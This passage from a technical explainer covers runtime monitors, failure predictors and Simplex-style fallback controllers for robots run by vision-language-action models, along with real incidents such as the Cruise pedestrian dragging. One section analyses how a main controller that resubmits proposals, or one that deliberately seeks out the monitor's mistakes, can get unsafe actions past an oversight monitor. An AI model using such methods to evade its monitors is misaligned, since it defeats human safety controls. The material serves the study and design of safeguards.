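The threshold $\delta_t$ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores of past runs to set a limit with a known rate of false alarms. Suppose the maker has 99 successful runs. It sorts the highest score from each run from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 95th. The highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The method makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but a 5% rate requires at least 19 runs. With only 18, a new successful run has a 1 in 19 chance of exceeding even the highest score, which is more than 5%.

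A constant threshold is a poor fit for scores that grow during a run, as the sum above does. *SAFE* therefore uses one that varies with time,

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t.$$

Some of the successful runs supply the average score $\mu_t$ at each time step and the usual spread around it. The others determine how large the allowance $h_t$ must be, in proportion to that spread, for all but a chosen share $\alpha$ of successful runs to stay below the threshold from beginning to end. The guarantee is then

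$$P(\text{alarm at any time} \mid \text{the run succeeds}) \le \alpha.$$

This formula does not use failed runs. A monitor that sounded an alarm at random in 5% of runs would satisfy a 5% limit on false alarms, but it would catch only 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a comparable limit on missed failures would require examples of failure, which their method does not use. A "95% confidence" figure on a monitor's data sheet is therefore not the share of failures it catches.

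The guarantee also depends on the new run coming from the same conditions as the calibration runs, an assumption that *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly for its own failure predictor. Distribution shift, such as a new task or an altered scene, breaks this assumption and weakens the guarantee when a monitor is most needed. *SAFE* set its thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to unfamiliar ones, and false alarms exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks. Römer and colleagues set the stricter threshold in the table above, which is also conformal, to allow false alarms in between 1% and 10% of successful runs, but it flagged 16% in tests that included altered scenes.

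A software update can have a similar effect. In one simulated benchmark, *SAFE* used two separately trained copies of the same VLA design, and each needed its own monitor because their internal features differed. Training took less than a minute, but collecting labelled runs takes much longer, and the maker of the warehouse robot might have to collect new ones every month.

### What later methods changed

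One weakness of *SAFE* is that its training treats every moment of a failed run as part of the failure. If the robot drives to the shelf and reaches correctly but then drops the crate, the network learns to give the whole sequence a high score. Ma and colleagues had people mark when a run went wrong. To save labour, they first trained a detector on the movement-based warning score described earlier, then had people label only the 15% of runs the detector was least certain about. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the area under the ROC curve rose from 68 to 82 with π0 and from 70 to 83 with π0-FAST, but did not rise with OpenVLA, an older model that outputs one action at a time. They report lower figures for the original method than *SAFE* does, partly because they trained on three tasks and tested on seven, whereas *SAFE* trained on seven and tested on three.

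Park and colleagues avoid the extra labels by training the network to score the most suspicious moment of a failed run higher than the most suspicious moment of a successful one. The network therefore has to locate the fault itself. They report that its alarms fell close to the moments human annotators marked.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) address distribution shift in *SAFECAST*. They add clutter and stray objects to the scene, reword the instructions, run the VLA again, and use the new runs both to train the monitor and to set its threshold. On a real robot, this raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.26 to 0.38 with π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 with π0-FAST. These numbers are not comparable with the ones above, because the curve is traced from only nine threshold settings and a monitor that always predicts failure would score zero.

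The results are less encouraging on another of their measures, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With π0 on the real robot, the new method scored 0.54 and the original 0.41, but always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, the new method scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues also concede that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under shift, and that it may do worse when the robot meets changes unlike those they added.

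In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to judge an action before the robot carries it out. One network estimates from the camera images whether the run is failing now. A second network uses the same images and the VLA's proposed actions to predict the first network's internal summary of the scene up to ten control steps later, then scores that prediction for risk. Either network can raise the alarm. Across four simulated settings, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of the percentage of failures caught and the percentage of successes left alone) was 80%. When the researchers gave the second network actions from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy in one of these settings fell from 76% to 67%, so it does use the proposed actions. On unfamiliar tasks, however, the complete monitor reached only 68%, against 65% for the better version of *SAFE* in the same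 test, and results varied between repetitions by more than this three-point difference.

This design is practical because it uses camera images and proposed actions and needs no access to the VLA's internals. Liu and colleagues trained it on OpenVLA and applied it unchanged to π0, where it scored 82%, compared with 87% for a monitor trained on π0 itself. A monitor trained on π0 and applied to OpenVLA scored 68%, compared with 77% for one trained on OpenVLA. After a software update, a monitor of this type might lose less performance than one that depends on internal features, though it would probably still lose some.

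### One real alarm in 57

Failures are common in most of these experiments. The real-robot data for *SAFE*, for example, contained as many failed runs as successful ones. A robot that a warehouse would pay for has to succeed nearly every time. With so few failures, a larger share of alarms would be false, even if the monitor's error rates stayed the same.

Suppose that the robot fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and that its monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. These would be very good results by the standards of the methods above. In 1,000 runs, the monitor raises on average 0.9 real alarms and 999 × 0.05, or about 50, false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

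$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 49.95} \approx \frac{1}{57}.$$

If half of all runs failed, as in the laboratory, about 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. The area under the ROC curve would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how common failures are.

Catching more failures would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. Even if a monitor caught every failure, only 1 in 51 alarms would be real if it still flagged 5% of successful runs. Reducing that 5% to 0.1% would make nearly half of the alarms real. At the rates in the first row of FIPER's results (72% of failures caught, 16% of successful runs flagged), about 1 alarm in 220 would be real.

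The number of alarms matters to operators as much as the proportion that are false. If 200 warehouse robots each attempt thirty tasks an hour, the fleet makes 6,000 runs an hour, of which 6 fail. The monitors raise about 305 alarms an hour, of which about 5 are real. If each alarm takes an operator two minutes, handling them all takes ten people. People also tend to respond more slowly, or stop responding, when alarms are nearly always false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

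One remedy is to have the robot respond to each alarm by pausing for five seconds and checking again, and call a person only if the second check also raises an alarm. With 300 false alarms an hour across the fleet, the pauses would take up 25 minutes of robot time an hour, about 0.2% of the total. This works only where pausing is safe. If the second check is as accurate as the first and their errors are unrelated, about 1 call in 4 would be for a real failure, but the share of missed failures would rise from 10% to 19%.

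FIPER requires two signs for the same reason, although its two scores are not independent. Where a failure could endanger people, Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm on either sign instead. With a suitable threshold, that version caught 93% of failures but also flagged 57% of successful runs. A warehouse could accept that rate of false alarms for an automatic slowdown near people but not for calls to an operator, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each response.

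### Early enough to act on

An alarm prevents harm only if

$$t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}},$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time between the arrival of the telling sensor data and the injury or damage. For the warehouse robot's base at full speed, the response alone takes three quarters of a second.

Monitors vary widely in computing time. Liu and colleagues timed several on a data-centre graphics card with π0.5, a VLA that needs 67 milliseconds to compute its actions. A monitor that uses the VLA's internal features added no measurable time. FIPER brought the total to 225 milliseconds because the VLA must generate many action chunks, and the base travels 34 centimetres in that time. The camera-based half of ReAP does not have to wait for the VLA and takes 10 milliseconds, during which the base travels 1.5 centimetres.

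How much warning the monitors give is less clear. In the simulated tests of ReAP, the first alarm came on average 40% of the way through a failed run, counting a missed failure as 100%. This average doesn't measure the time between the alarm and the failure. In a 20-second run, an alarm at 40% comes after 8 seconds. That gives 4 seconds' warning if the crate falls at 12 seconds, but none if it falls at 7.

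*SAFE* compared its monitor's alarms with the failure times marked by people who watched recordings, and many alarms came first. But when a robot froze or kept missing its grasp, the annotators marked a failure only after it had been stuck for a few seconds or had tried several times, which made it easier for an alarm to come first. In one simulated benchmark, the monitor flagged 40% of the eventual failures immediately after the first time step, before the robot could have done anything wrong. Those alarms probably reflect a difficult task or starting position. They could still be useful, because an operator can withdraw a task without risk before the robot has moved.

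These experiments also do not show how many failures an alarm would have prevented. In the real-robot tests of ReAP, the robot carried on regardless of the alarms, and Ma and colleagues leave intervention to future work. The outcome after an alarm depends on the fallback controller and how much time it has to act.

ReAP's forecast, for example, covers only ten control steps, which last 0.2 seconds at 50 commands a second. That could be enough near people if the robot already obeys the speed rule, because a base moving at 0.3 metres per second can stop in 0.15 seconds. It is far too short at full speed. Some arm failures are even faster. In one real-robot example in *SAFE*, the alarm came after the object had slipped out of the gripper. Once a crate slips from a height of one metre, it reaches the floor in 0.45 seconds, and no movement of the robot can protect a foot beneath it.

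## How does a fallback controller work?

In most designs, a fallback controller takes over after an alarm. It can be simple because it doesn't have to do the robot's job. For the base of the warehouse robot, a routine that applies the brakes would be enough. It is harder to decide when the controller has to take over, which depends on the brakes, the sensors and the delays between them.

### The Simplex architecture

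Most fallback designs derive from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It was originally designed to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

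The architecture has four parts. The main controller, here the VLA, proposes a command in every control cycle. The monitor predicts whether the robot could still reach safety after carrying out that command. If it could, the switch sends the command to the motors. Otherwise, the switch sends one from the fallback controller.

"Could still reach safety" has an exact meaning, because a robot can be in a state that breaks no rule and yet leads unavoidably to an accident. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but it can't stop in time. If $A$ is the set of all states that break no safety rule, the recoverable set is

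$$R = \{x \in A : \text{the fallback controller, starting from } x, \text{ keeps the robot in } A \text{ from then on}\}.$$

The state $x$ of the warehouse robot's base consists of its speed and its distance to the nearest person. The set depends on the fallback controller as well as the rule, so better brakes make it larger.

The switch has to happen inside $R$, because outside it the fallback controller can no longer prevent the accident, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The monitor therefore predicts what state the robot will be in at the next check if it carries out the VLA's command. If that state lies in $R$, the monitor lets the command through. If not, the fallback controller takes over at once, while the robot is still in $R$. As long as the predictions are right, a robot that starts in $R$ never leaves it, whatever the VLA proposes. This holds however the VLA works, which makes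 the architecture attractive for controllers that engineers cannot verify.

### A person walks towards the robot

Suppose that the base is moving at $v = 1.5$ metres per second and a person is walking towards it at $w = 1.6$ metres per second, a brisk pace. The base must come to a standstill before they meet. (Standing still is a safe state for this robot, though not for every machine.) If $t$ is the time from detection to the start of braking and $a$ is the deceleration, the gap at detection must be at least

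$$g = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right).$$

The gap has to cover the distance the base travels before the brakes act, its braking distance, and the distance the person walks in the meantime. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the base travels 0.45 metres before braking and 0.56 metres while braking, about 1.0 metre in all. That takes 1.05 seconds, during which the person walks 1.7 metres, so the gap has to be about 2.7 metres.

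| Delay before braking | Deceleration | Base travels | Person walks | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 1.0 m | 1.7 m | 2.7 m |
| 0.3 s | 1.5 m/s² (worn brakes) | 1.2 m | 2.1 m | 3.3 m |
| 1.0 s | 2 m/s² | 2.1 m | 2.8 m | 4.9 m |

A one-second delay could arise if the monitor waits for several camera images to show the same thing, or if its data cross a congested radio link. This delay reduces the distance between robot and person more than worn brakes do, because the two approach each other at 3.1 metres per second until the brakes act.

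At full speed and with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the recoverable set contains only gaps of 2.7 metres or more. If the person is 2 metres away when the monitor reacts, the robot has broken no rule, but it will still be moving at 0.7 metres per second when they collide.

The monitor also has to allow for the time until its next check. At 20 checks a second, the gap shrinks by up to 16 centimetres between checks, so the threshold rises to about 2.85 metres. If the monitor could intervene only between the VLA's action chunks, which last 0.32 seconds, the threshold would be about 3.7 metres. Checking each command on its way to the motors therefore makes more sense than checking each chunk.

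A robot that halts whenever somebody comes within 3 metres will get little done in a busy aisle. At 0.5 metres per second it needs a gap of only 1.1 metres, so the fallback controller can slow the base first and halt it only if the person keeps approaching. The same formula gives a speed limit for blind corners. If a worker could step out from behind a rack 1 metre away, the base must travel at no more than 0.43 metres per second, because at any higher speed it would be outside the recoverable set before the sensors could detect anyone.

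### When the robot differs from its model

The recoverable set is easy to calculate for a base that brakes in a straight line. It is harder to calculate for a fallback controller that also steers, and researchers have developed several methods for doing so. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) uses a mathematical function to prove that the system cannot cross from one region of states into another while the fallback controller is running it.

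*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested such a calculation on a real wheeled delivery robot. The robot has the same top speed as the warehouse robot and had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. The fallback controller was a standard path-following algorithm with two alternative settings. For each setting, a computer divided the possible combinations of sideways error and heading error into small cells and kept those from which it could prove the robot would return to the path without exceeding the limit. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The check while driving took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control cycle.

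The researchers then sabotaged the main controller by reversing its steering commands. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, having the monitor look one cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of the path in all 4,000 runs. The real robot strayed 5 to 11 metres with the same look-ahead. With a ten-cycle look-ahead it still broke the limit three times, by at most 11 centimetres, and with fifteen cycles it stayed within 0.69 metres throughout.

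The proof was correct for the equations, but they left out wheel slip, acceleration limits and the delay before the motors respond. Looking further ahead compensated for these omissions, but Jäger and colleagues found the right look-ahead distance by trial and hope to replace it with a certified margin. With a twelve-cycle look-ahead, the system also kept a neural network trained on human driving within 0.41 metres of an urban path, but in only three runs.

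### Correcting commands instead of replacing them

A Simplex switch discards the VLA's command entirely. A safety filter changes it only as much as necessary. The most common filters use a control barrier function, a number $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter picks the command $u$ closest to the VLA's own that satisfies

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x),$$

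where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant chosen by the engineer. Far from the edge, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so $h$ never becomes negative.

Suppose that the warehouse robot must stay half a metre away from a person who is standing still, so that $h = d - 0.5$. Driving towards the person at speed $v$ reduces $h$ by $v$ metres every second, and the inequality becomes

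$$v \le \gamma\,(d - 0.5).$$

With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the filter allows speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, 0.5 at 1 metre and zero at half a metre. At 1 metre, the filter reduces a VLA command of 1.2 metres per second to 0.5 and leaves a command of 0.4 unchanged.

Hobbs and colleagues value these filters because their corrections are smooth and interfere as little as possible. But the inequality is only useful if the robot can satisfy it. With $\gamma = 2$, the filter would allow full speed until the person was 1.25 metres away and then require a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, while the brakes can deliver only 2. Even with $\gamma = 1$, a person walking towards the robot would raise the required deceleration to 3.1. The engineer can avoid this by defining $h$ as the actual gap minus the gap $g$ needed at the current speed. The filter then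 depends on the same estimates of braking and delay as the Simplex switch.

Jäger and colleagues list further weaknesses. For machines with complicated dynamics, the search for the closest safe command may not finish in time, and conflicting constraints may leave no command that satisfies them all. Small fluctuations near the edge can also turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out motors. A Simplex switch can avoid this by returning control to the VLA only once the robot is well inside the recoverable set. This makes interruptions longer, and a cautious estimate of the set makes them more frequent. For the base of the warehouse robot, a filter on speed backed by a hard stop would probably interrupt work less than a switch alone.

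### Twelve saved aircraft

US Air Force F-16 fighter jets have carried a fallback controller, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since late 2014. The main controller is the pilot, who, like an AI controller, cannot be formally verified. Auto GCAS uses the jet's position and performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

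Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit warning and repeated radio calls from his instructor did not stop the dive. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Auto GCAS*, a page from around 2020 by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory, another of the developers, had earlier counted 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. For comparison, an Air Force text republished by DefenceTalk counts 34 F-16s flown into the ground between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of such deaths. A count of saves cannot confirm that figure, because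 it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. The saves do show that a simple controller can rescue a machine from an operator whose behaviour nobody can predict.

The F-16's runtime assurance relies on extensive verification that the developers did before the Air Force adopted this fallback controller. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 141 hours of test flights and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, the last of them over Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada. If none of the recoveries failed, the failure-free formula gives a failure rate below 0.2% per recovery, with 95% confidence, in conditions like those of the tests.

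Auto GCAS also had an easier sensing problem than a warehouse robot has, because mountains stay where the map shows them while people move around. But it still depends on equipment that can fail. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared at sea after its pilot reported a fault in the mission computer. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that the jet did not have Auto GCAS, which is difficult to fit to older models with analogue flight controls. A former F-16 instructor pilot told the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews that the system would not have worked anyway with a failed mission computer, because it takes its data from there. He was commenting within days of the loss, and his remark does not establish what caused the crash.

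Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting Auto GCAS to two more types of aircraft. For drones, the standards organisation ASTM has published a general practice, F3269-21, which describes a runtime assurance architecture and gives guidance to applicants who must ensure that an unmanned aircraft with complex functions remains acceptably safe. Applicants under this standard still need approval, and they use runtime assurance to obtain it.

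### Can the main controller change without a new safety argument?

The maker of the warehouse robot updates its VLA every month, so it would benefit greatly if the safety argument covered only the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller. Hobbs and colleagues say runtime assurance makes this possible, so engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change the main controller. They add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in safety but does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

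One reason for this caution is that the switch enforces only the rules engineers give it. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated cars faulty instructions, such as routes that skipped a required checkpoint or crossed a restricted zone. A Simplex monitor designed to prevent collisions detected none of these faults in 108 drives, and the cars completed 44% of their missions with or without it. A monitor that also checked the mission rules detected 59% of the faults and raised the completion rate to 73%. Similarly, an updated VLA could drive the warehouse robot into a closed aisle at a safe speed, and the switch would not intervene unless it had a rule about closed aisles.

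A less obvious problem arises when the main controller can try again. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, analyse it mathematically in a September preprint that they mark as a draft, version 0.5. They consider a monitor that tests each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. If the monitor rejects a proposal, the main controller submits another. When ten proposals in a row are unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

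$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

With fifty proposals it is 92%. This can happen even if the main controller is not malicious, because many planners generate several candidates and use the best one or the first that passes.

Ten unsafe proposals in a row are a severe case, and a VLA that usually finds a safe action on its second attempt runs a much smaller risk. The 40% also assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. If the monitor makes the same mistake about every proposal, for example because a sensor has missed a person, ten attempts are no riskier than one. If its mistakes never coincide, the probability rises to 50%. The 40% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real robot. But the promise is still flawed, because the risk depends on how many proposals the VLA makes, how varied they are and how many are unsafe, and an update can change all of these while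 the monitor stays the same.

### Certifying a whole set of actions

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose determining every permitted action before looking at any proposal. Suppose the lidar measures the person's distance as 2.0 metres, give or take 0.1 metres. The monitor assumes the worst case of 1.9 metres, calculates from the gap formula that the base can stop in time from any speed up to 1.04 metres per second, and permits only speeds up to that limit. An unsafe speed gets through only if the lidar is wrong by more than 0.1 metres, and that does not become more likely when the VLA submits more proposals.

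Wan and colleagues prove that this property is exactly what the monitor needs. If one considers every possible main controller, including one that sees the true state of the world and deliberately looks for the monitor's mistakes, the highest probability of carrying out an unsafe action equals the probability that the permitted set contains one. For a whole period of operation, they derive the limit

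$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the range estimated from the sensors, $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the monitor miscalculates the permitted set at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the risk that remains after the fallback controller is verified. The VLA does not appear in the formula.

The sum explains the recommendation that the monitor calculate the set by a fixed procedure, which adds nothing to the limit if it is correct, rather than by random sampling. At 20 checks a second, the monitor makes 72,000 checks an hour, so a sampling method with an error rate of one in a million per check would add about 7 percentage points an hour to the limit.

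The guarantee holds only if the VLA has no other route to the motors and the monitor never relaxes its check because of anything the VLA reports, such as high confidence in its own plan. The estimate of the robot's surroundings must also remain valid whichever controller is driving. Wan and colleagues point out that a monitor calibrated on runs of one controller does not automatically meet this condition. That rules out failure predictors such as *SAFE*, but a speed limit based on lidar distances can remain valid after the VLA is updated.

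### When the sensors cannot tell two situations apart

No method of choosing permitted actions can make up for missing information. Wan and colleagues consider two situations in which different actions are safe. Driving at full speed past the end of a rack is safe if nobody is behind it and unsafe if a worker is about to step out. They prove that

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit on the risk that the monitor permits an unsafe action when the worker is there, $\beta$ is the largest acceptable probability that it forbids full speed when the aisle is empty, and $\delta$ measures how different the sensor data are in the two situations. A value of 0 means that the data have the same distribution in both, and 1 means that they always differ.

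If the rack blocks the lidar completely, $\delta$ is 0. A maker who accepts a risk of at most 1% must then let the monitor prevent full speed at least 99% of the time when the aisle is empty. An extra camera that raised $\delta$ to 0.5 would reduce this minimum to 49%. Faster computers and better software would not reduce it, because it applies to any rule that uses the same data.

The robot can still operate safely in such a place. The warehouse can put up a barrier so that nobody can stand behind the rack, or the robot can drive at a speed that is safe whether or not someone is there, such as the 0.43 metres per second calculated above. Poor sensing then causes delays rather than injuries, as long as the designers have recognised the blind spot.

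### The work left for the test track

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* shows that checks during operation can replace verifying the fallback controller in advance, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. Such designs check a complete sequence of commands before the robot relies on it and keep the last safe sequence in reserve. Jäger and colleagues warn that these checks may take too long on a robot's small onboard computer. The checks also need a correct model of the machine, so engineers have to verify the checker and the model instead of the controller.

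Verifying the warehouse robot's fallback controller mainly means testing the brakes with heavy loads, on slopes and on wet floors. Stopping could also create a new hazard, because hard braking with a crate held high might tip the robot over.

The switch is a small program that engineers can examine thoroughly, but it must also run on time. Nesti and colleagues note that the response times of neural networks vary widely, because their software and graphics processors are designed for average speed rather than predictable speed. They therefore divide one chip into two isolated parts. The neural network runs in one, while the sensors, motors, monitor and fallback controller run in the other. Either a late or a dangerous command from the network can trigger the switch. Engineers still have to measure the delay between the two parts, because each extra tenth of a second adds 31 centimetres to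 the gap the warehouse robot needs.

Errors in the braking model are similarly serious. A monitor threshold set for good brakes is 59 centimetres too short for a robot with worn ones. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical faults can change a machine's behaviour so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. The maker can set the threshold for the worst brakes it will tolerate, but then somebody has to make sure that no robot in service has worse ones.

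Testing the sensors takes the most effort, because everything else depends on them. To show with 95% confidence that the lidar misses no more than one person in a thousand, the maker needs about 3,000 staged encounters without a miss. These have to include people who are crouching, carrying boxes or partly hidden by a rack.

If all of this holds up, the maker can change the VLA every month without repeating the argument about collisions with the base. It must still repeat the argument for hazards that no rule in the monitor covers. For example, a new version might place crates too close to the edge of a shelf, and they could fall after the robot had left, even though the robot stayed inside its recoverable set the whole time.

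## What if stopping is not safe?

The fallback controllers described so far stop the machine. That suits the warehouse robot, because a wheeled base stays where it is when its motors lose power. Other machines can't reach a safe state as easily. A two-legged robot falls over if its motors lose power. A car that has just hit somebody may do more harm by pulling over than by staying where it is, and if hundreds of cars stop on the same evening, they can block an ambulance.

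### Robots that need power to stand

A machine is statically stable if its centre of mass lies above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground and it can hold that position without power. The warehouse robot's base meets this condition. A two-legged robot standing still may also have its centre of mass above its feet, but its motors have to keep its knees from folding. While it walks, its centre of mass moves beyond the supporting foot, and it stays up only because it puts the other foot down in time. This is dynamic stability, and it lasts only as long as the sensors, controller and motors work.

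Suppose that the maker offers a two-legged version of its robot, 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kilograms, with its centre of mass at a height $l$ of 0.9 metres. The power fails in mid-step, when the robot is leaning by 5 degrees, and brakes lock its joints. If it topples from rest like a mass on a rigid pole, its lean at first grows as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right),$$

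where $\theta_0$ is the lean at the start and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The lean reaches 10 degrees after 0.4 seconds and 20 degrees after 0.6. The robot hits the floor after about 1.1 seconds, and it can strike anyone within 1.7 metres.

A controlled crouch reduces the harm from a fall. Lowering the centre of mass to 0.4 metres cuts the energy of the fall from about 530 joules to 235, and a crouched robot also reaches less far when it topples. If the robot gets down on its hands and knees, it is statically stable and has reached a safe state. But it needs working motors for perhaps a second to get there, so the designer has to provide a reserve battery and a balance controller that survives the fault. If the fault is in a knee motor, the robot may not be able to crouch at all. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies,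 lists control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls among recent research trends.

The emergency stop is also harder to design. On many machines, the button cuts power to the motors at once. A worker pinned against a shelf by the robot's arm needs that, but cutting power could also drop 60 kilograms on a worker standing beside the robot. One compromise would be to stop the arms immediately and keep the legs powered until the robot has crouched.

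Existing safety standards leave these robots out. According to a 2025 proposal for a new standard, which the British trade association MTA circulated for comment, the ISO standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply to industrial sites. The proposal also says that companies already use these robots.

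The new standard will be ISO 25785-1. Carole Franklin of the American automation association A3 told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee defined the class by its hazard. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels.

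Franklin expected publication around May 2028, which she called fast for a standard. In June 2026, ISO listed the text as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements can still change. The German standards institute DIN lists a parallel European draft, begun in January 2026. The standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. Until it is published, a maker who relies on a crouch or a controlled fall has to justify that choice without a dedicated ISO standard.

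### The car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. Then it started again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

This second movement was a fallback. As Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes, the software could respond to a collision by staying where it was or by pulling over out of traffic. It chose according to the other road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the choice in an analysis that Cruise (2024) published with its lawyers' report:

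| Seconds after impact | Events on the road | The software's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph | The collision was on the side of the car |
| 1.78 | The car stopped in the outermost lane with her underneath | This was not yet an acceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph | The way to a better place was open |
| 5.8 | One rear wheel had turned differently from the others because it was on her leg | A wheel-speed sensor had failed |
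| 8.8 | The car came to rest | |

The first row gives the assessment that triggered the fallback. The software estimated the point of impact from the tracked object's position just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying low and mostly hidden from the lidars, which detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but the software rated a side collision as less severe and made the car pull over. The car was already in the right lane, but a second error made it move anyway, because its map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

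The dragging ended early because of another error, in which a diagnostic wrongly reported a broken wheel sensor. The car could otherwise have travelled up to 100 feet, according to the lawyers' report quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024).

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, but the software had the object's position wrong. Recognising the object as a person would not have changed the response, because the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian when it chose what to do after a collision.

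The industry calls the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a car in this condition has come to a stable stop, but the risk is not guaranteed to be minimal. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving off. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after any collision, and should not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including under the car. He suspects that public criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. Cruise recalled 950 units for a software update that would have kept the car stationary.

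### When every car asks for help

Remote assistance is a fallback in which a person looks through the machine's cameras and advises it or confirms its plan. It is poorly suited to emergencies that develop within seconds. At full speed, the warehouse robot would travel 7.5 metres in the five seconds that Cruise's staff took to connect. Remote assistance works better once a machine has stopped and cannot continue on its own, provided it can safely wait for an answer.

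On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

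The city's account is harsher. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Both accounts can be true, because a car can cross several junctions correctly and stall at the next.

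A staff that is large enough on ordinary days can fall behind quickly when every machine has the same problem. Suppose that the 200 warehouse robots share two remote operators, who need two minutes for each request and can therefore handle 60 an hour. If each robot asks for help once every ten hours, 20 requests arrive in an hour and the operators have time to spare. Then a faulty update makes every robot stop and ask after 15 minutes of work. If $N$ robots work for a time $T$ between requests and stand still for an average time $W$ at each one, they make $N/(T+W)$ requests an hour. This cannot exceed the operators' capacity $C$, so

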